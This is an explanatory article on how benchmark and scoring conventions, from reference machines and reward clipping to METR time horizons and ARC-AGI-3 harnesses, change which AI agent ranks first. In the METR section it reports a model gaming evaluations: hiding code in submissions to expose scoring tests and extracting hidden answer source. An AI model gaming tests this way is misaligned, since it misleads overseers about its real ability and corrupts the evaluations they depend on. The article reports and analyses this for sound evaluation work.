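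In 2011 trials that Legg and Veness discuss, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested both people and programs in small environments with three, six or nine states. People did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. But a test that cannot distinguish a person from a simple Q-learning program is not measuring general intelligence in the usual sense. Because these trials are early and small, they are better evidence of the difficulty of choosing environments than of any flaw in the idea of sampling them.

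### Dependence on the reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. On a machine that resembles a list-processing language, list problems have short programs and so get more weight. The choice of machine can completely change how agents rank under the universal intelligence formula. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant number of bits, which is often considered harmless for complexity itself, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the formula.

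Leike and Hutter show that some reference machines make an agent's score depend almost entirely on one environment. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1 forever if the agent first presses the left button, and 0 forever if it first presses the right button. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, and scores are scaled from 0 to 1, every agent that starts with "left" scores at least 0.999 and every agent that starts with "right" scores at most 0.001.

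Even AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding for any real computer, can score badly on some reference machines, although by construction it has the highest universal intelligence on its own. If its first action is "right", the machine just described gives it almost the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation.

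Requiring that a machine can run ordinary programs with little extra code would not exclude such machines, because dividing the weight of all ordinary environments by 1,000 takes only about ten extra bits per program. Leike and Hutter consider also requiring that the ordinary machine can imitate the strange one with little extra code, but object that somebody still has to choose the ordinary machine.

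Legg and Veness accept that problematic machines exist but expect a simple, natural one to work well. In their experiments, changing the number of symbols or the order of the outputs had little effect on the results, but they tested only variations on a single machine. They also argue that very capable agents would do well on any machine if they could first practise on sample environments. Practice would help with the two buttons, since the agent would already know which one to press. But the score would then partly measure how well the agent had prepared for that machine.

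### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via Ultrafilters* (Samuel Alexander, 2019) compares agents without giving them numerical scores. Each environment counts as one vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin.

Simple majority voting can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. For example, with three environments, agent A can beat B in two, B can beat C in two, and C can beat A in two.

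| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Alexander avoids such circles by using an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which sets of environments are decisive, meaning large enough to decide a vote. For any set, either that set or the set of all remaining environments is decisive, but not both. Adding environments to a decisive set leaves it decisive, and the overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive. If agent A beats agent B throughout one decisive set and B beats agent C throughout another, then A beats C wherever the two sets overlap, so A beats C overall.

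With finitely many environments, an ultrafilter voting rule always lets a single environment decide which agent wins. With infinitely many, some ultrafilters avoid this, but under them no finite set of environments is decisive, so the results of any test that ends in limited time can't affect which agent wins. The choice of ultrafilter is also arbitrary, much like the choice of reference machine, and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently.

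## How do benchmark conventions change which agent wins?

Universal measures cover infinitely many environments, so researchers compare real agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for training and scoring. Many of these rules began as practical shortcuts. Each affects what the benchmark measures, and some affect which agent ranks first.

The best-known benchmark in reinforcement learning is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed how much the methods for evaluating agents on these games had diverged, and proposed a standard one.

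### Training on one objective and scoring another

Atari games award points on very different scales. Larger rewards cause larger updates to a neural network, so settings that work in one game can fail in another. DQN, the deep Q-network that researchers first tested on these games, therefore clips every reward r to the range from −1 to 1:

clipped reward = max(−1, min(1, r))

Clipping rewards makes the updates more comparable, but *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that it radically changes the objective. If every reward is at least 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores and ignores how much. Suppose it can shoot either five small ships worth 20 points each or one large ship worth 500. The large ship is worth five times as much in the game, but the agent gets more clipped reward from shooting the small ships, 5 instead of 1.

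Pop-Art, an alternative to reward clipping, keeps the original rewards and rescales the values that the network learns. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) compares the two approaches on 57 games. Without either, typical update sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this factor to almost 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100. Pop-Art also changed how the agent played. In Time Pilot, for example, the agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level.

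Clipping often works well even though the agent trains on the wrong objective. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy in many Atari games, and reports a much higher mean score with clipping than with the alternatives it tested. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play all 57 games, with and without clipping. The table gives their median scores, where 100% is human level.

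| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |
| Baseline without Pop-Art | about 60% | close to 0% |

The Pop-Art agent wins with both clipped and unclipped rewards, but its lead doubles when they are unclipped. Clipping therefore hides much of the difference between algorithms that can handle large rewards and those that can't. Most later agents did not clip rewards. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the usual way to handle unclipped rewards became a function that compresses large values, which Agent57 and several other large-scale agents used.

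The discount causes a second mismatch. An Atari score is the plain total of the points in an episode, but most agents train on a discounted return because a shorter horizon is easier to learn. In the usual Atari set-up, each action lasts four frames, so 100 steps take about seven seconds. With γ = 0.99, a reward that far away has a weight of 0.37. An agent choosing between 10 points now and 25 points after 100 steps will take the 10, because the discounted value of the 25 is only 9.2.

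A third mismatch concerns lives. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) points out that DQN and two of its successors, Rainbow and IQN, ended a training episode at the first lost life but played until the game was over in tests. They were therefore trained to maximize points per life but scored on points per game. The two goals usually favor the same play, because staying alive helps with both. But suppose a player has three lives, normally earns 200 points with each, and can sacrifice the first, earning nothing with it, to open a door that lets each remaining life earn 500. The sacrifice raises the total from 600 to 1,000. An agent that treats a lost life as the end never opens the door, because it counts only the 200 points it would lose with the first life.

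Ending an episode when the agent loses a life changes what it learns about the future, as hidden time limits do. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, found that this shortcut improved performance in some of the simpler games. The paper also cites earlier evidence that it harms performance in others, because the agent can't learn the full consequences of losing a life. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tests a milder version, in which the game continues after a lost life but the algorithm still records an ending. It concludes that scores obtained using information about lost lives are not comparable with scores obtained without it.

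Some conventions change the environment in which agents are tested. The original Atari environment is deterministic, so an agent can score well by replaying a memorised list of actions without using the screen. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions", which make the environment repeat the previous action at each step with a fixed probability, often 0.25. At that probability, a memorised sequence of 20 actions, each different from the one before, runs unaltered only 0.3% of the time. Sticky actions can drastically change the score of an algorithm that exploits determinism without harming DQN's, so they can change which of the two scores higher.

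### Means, medians and interquartile means

After testing, researchers combine the scores from all runs and games into a single number, traditionally the mean or median. The scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They also suggest the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as 1, counting scores above the target as a shortfall of zero.

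The table applies these measures to three invented algorithms, each with one run on eight games.

| Algorithm | Scores | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 20 | 2.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Q | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| R | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

P has the highest mean because of a single game. Q has the highest median, although it scores nothing in three games. R has the highest interquartile mean (IQM) and the smallest optimality gap, although it reaches human level in only two games, compared with five for Q.

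The ranking of real algorithms also depends on how their scores are aggregated. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results from agents trained on 200 million frames of each Atari game. DreamerV2 and M-IQN scored more than 50 times the human level in the game James Bond, which raised their mean scores. The algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean (IQM). The ranking changed again under the optimality gap, because some newer algorithms beat their predecessors on average but seem to do worse in games where agents have not yet reached human level.

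The choice of score threshold can change whether IQN or Rainbow wins. IQN appears to have a larger share of runs above any threshold of 2 or higher, while Rainbow appears to have a larger share above any lower threshold. Rainbow is therefore the better choice for someone who wants human-level play in as many games as possible, and IQN for someone who wants scores far above human level.

The number of runs can also affect a ranking by median, because the median of scores averaged over only a few runs is biased, and the size and direction of the bias depend on the algorithm. On the Atari 100k benchmark, the expected median of the SPR algorithm differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, which is more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over DrQ(ε). Published results for the five algorithms studied came from 5, 10 or 20 runs, so their medians had different biases.

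How scores are rescaled can also change which agent wins. Papers on Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests how well agents generalise, often divided each score by PPO's. If PPO earns 0.1 in one game and a new algorithm earns 1, that tenfold improvement can outweigh losses in several other games. Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend rescaling by the estimated lowest and highest possible scores. They also calculated that UCB-DrAC, which its developers had presented as an improvement on an algorithm called PLR, had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR on a randomly chosen game.

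Two studies followed these recommendations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified Atari games. It averages scores over the modified versions of each game, so that games with more versions don't count more, and then reports the IQM over all games and runs. Its 95% bootstrap interval comes from recalculating the IQM on many random resamples of the runs. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores each run by its mean return over the last 10% of training and also reports the IQM with bootstrap intervals.

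The IQM is a poor choice when failures matter. In Tanaka and Mahmood's pendulum task, about 30% of PPO's runs failed. The IQM would discard the best and worst 25% of runs, so failures would make up only about a tenth of those that remained. The IQM is also a poor choice for very hard benchmarks, because an agent that scores zero in three quarters of the environments has an IQM of zero however well it does in the others.

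### One attempt, any success or every success

Many newer benchmarks test agents in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A typical task ends in success or failure, and the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Suppose agent A solves every task half the time, while agent B always solves 45% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

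| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 45% |
| Any success in four attempts | 94% | 45% |
| Four successes in four attempts | 6% | 45% |

If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and every time with probability pᵏ. The benchmark averages these values over the tasks. Suppose agent A solves every task with probability 0.5, while agent B always solves 45% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A leads by 50% to 45% on one attempt, but B leads by 45% to 25% when two attempts must both succeed.

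The any-success rule suits work that is easy to check, such as a program with reliable tests, because the user can discard the failures. When an agent issues refunds without supervision, any failure may harm a customer, so the every-success rule is more suitable.

Real agents fall between A and B. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each task in its software suite six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Its score on these tasks would be about 33% if every attempt had to succeed and 67% if one success was enough.

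SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what a compiled program does. Under the any-success rule, GPT-6 Astra recently scored 99.2% within four attempts, according to the software developer Simon Willison's summary of OpenAI's own launch results. If attempts are independent, its single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 70%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 99.2%, if it solves each task either every time or never. It might solve as few as 24% of the tasks on all four attempts. An agent with a lower SRE-Bench score could therefore be more reliable.

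The every-success rule is less common. One benchmark that uses it is τ-bench, which dates from 2024 and has agents deal with simulated customers.

### METR's time horizons

METR combines its results into a time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times human experts took in their successful attempts. METR fits a curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

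On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The two values for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that k is about 0.58, so its odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 40 minutes would rank below it on the first measure and above it on the second.

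The better threshold depends on what the user needs. A user who can try again may prefer the 50% horizon, while one who needs dependable results should look at the 80% horizon or a stricter one. Extrapolating the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. It also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown very similarly over time, so the choice of threshold affects the ranking of two models more than the overall trend.

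The choice of tasks has had a smaller effect. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite with new software, and most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

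Cheating made a much larger difference to the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

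| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | far outside the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if the four cheating attempts are discarded. The first figure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, and the second how often it gets past the scoring program. The third estimates its skill, but only if it would have solved the discarded tasks honestly at the same rate as the others. It will be too high if the model cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution. For Sol, discarding the cheating attempts also left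 METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

The rule for scoring cheating affects which agent wins. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under a more lenient rule, Sol's horizon is more than 270 hours, which would put it far ahead of both. The lenient comparison is somewhat unfair, because the other two models' horizons still count cheating as failure and could also rise under the lenient rule. Even under the standard rule, Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to rank the three models.

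METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, which makes the 270-hour figure implausible as a measure of ordinary skill. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a benchmark that states its rules more clearly might rank the same models differently.

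### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar game without instructions. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses one action per turn, and must discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores the agent by how many actions it needs in comparison with people. In the original version from March 2026, the score for a completed level was

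level score = min(1, h/a)²

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the number used by the second-best of ten human testers. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, and the final score is the mean over all games.

Squaring the ratio can decide which agent wins. Suppose agent C completes all five levels with twice as many actions as the human, while agent D matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck.

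| Scoring rule | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 100% | 60% |
| Ratio h/a, with weighted levels | 50% | 40% |
| Squared ratio, with weighted levels | 25% | 40% |

The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. To save money, it also stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as an average person, so an agent one action away from the solution gets nothing.

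The best model at the benchmark's launch depends on which version of the paper one reads.

| Model | March 2026 version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

ARC Prize changed the scoring between the two versions, on April 14 according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The foundation moved the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 1.0 to 1.15 times the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single unusually efficient or lucky person should not set the standard, and that one weak level should not spoil the score of an agent that does well in the rest of the game.

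Because the formula squares the ratio, changing the baseline can have a large effect. If the second-best player needed 10 actions on a level and the median player needed 14, an agent that used 40 would score 6% against the second-best player and 12% against the median. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.6's score doubled, but not why GPT-5.4's fell, since an easier baseline and a higher cap never lower a score for the same actions. New runs or changes to the games must also have contributed, and the changelog lists new versions of some games on the same day.

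The differences between the models' scores are tiny. The models played 55 games, so completing the easy first level of one game at human efficiency adds 1/15 × 1/55, or 0.12 percentage points, to a model's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by exactly that much in March. At launch, the benchmark showed that all four models were far below human performance, but it couldn't show which of them was best.

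### The same model in two harnesses

By September 2026 scores were much higher, and the main dispute was over the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model, returns its action to the game and determines what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

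The table shows Astra's scores at several settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best reasoning setting was maximum in the Standard harness but high in the Provider Adapter harness, where it beat maximum by only 1.3 points. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

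OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

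OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, because the settings it recommends belong to its own products. But the foundation's tests of Astra confirm that these settings make a large difference. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all run under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness is better for predicting what a customer will get, since OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

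Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's lead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra leads by 62.7% to 7.8%. Astra wins either way, but mixing harnesses could easily reverse the ranking of two models closer in ability.

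Scores from harnesses designed for particular games are even harder to interpret. In early tests, a harness that researchers had built for a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize therefore keeps such systems off its official leaderboard and lists their self-reported results separately on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which includes a system called Tycho with a score of 100% on the 25 public games. The public games are easier than the private ones, and ARC Prize has shown that a program can also score 100% on them by replaying human moves.

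The comparison with humans also depends on conventions. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. That is closer to an any-success rule than to a typical person's score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games under the efficiency formula. By that estimate, an agent that scored 60% on those games would beat the average tester, even though people can solve all of them.
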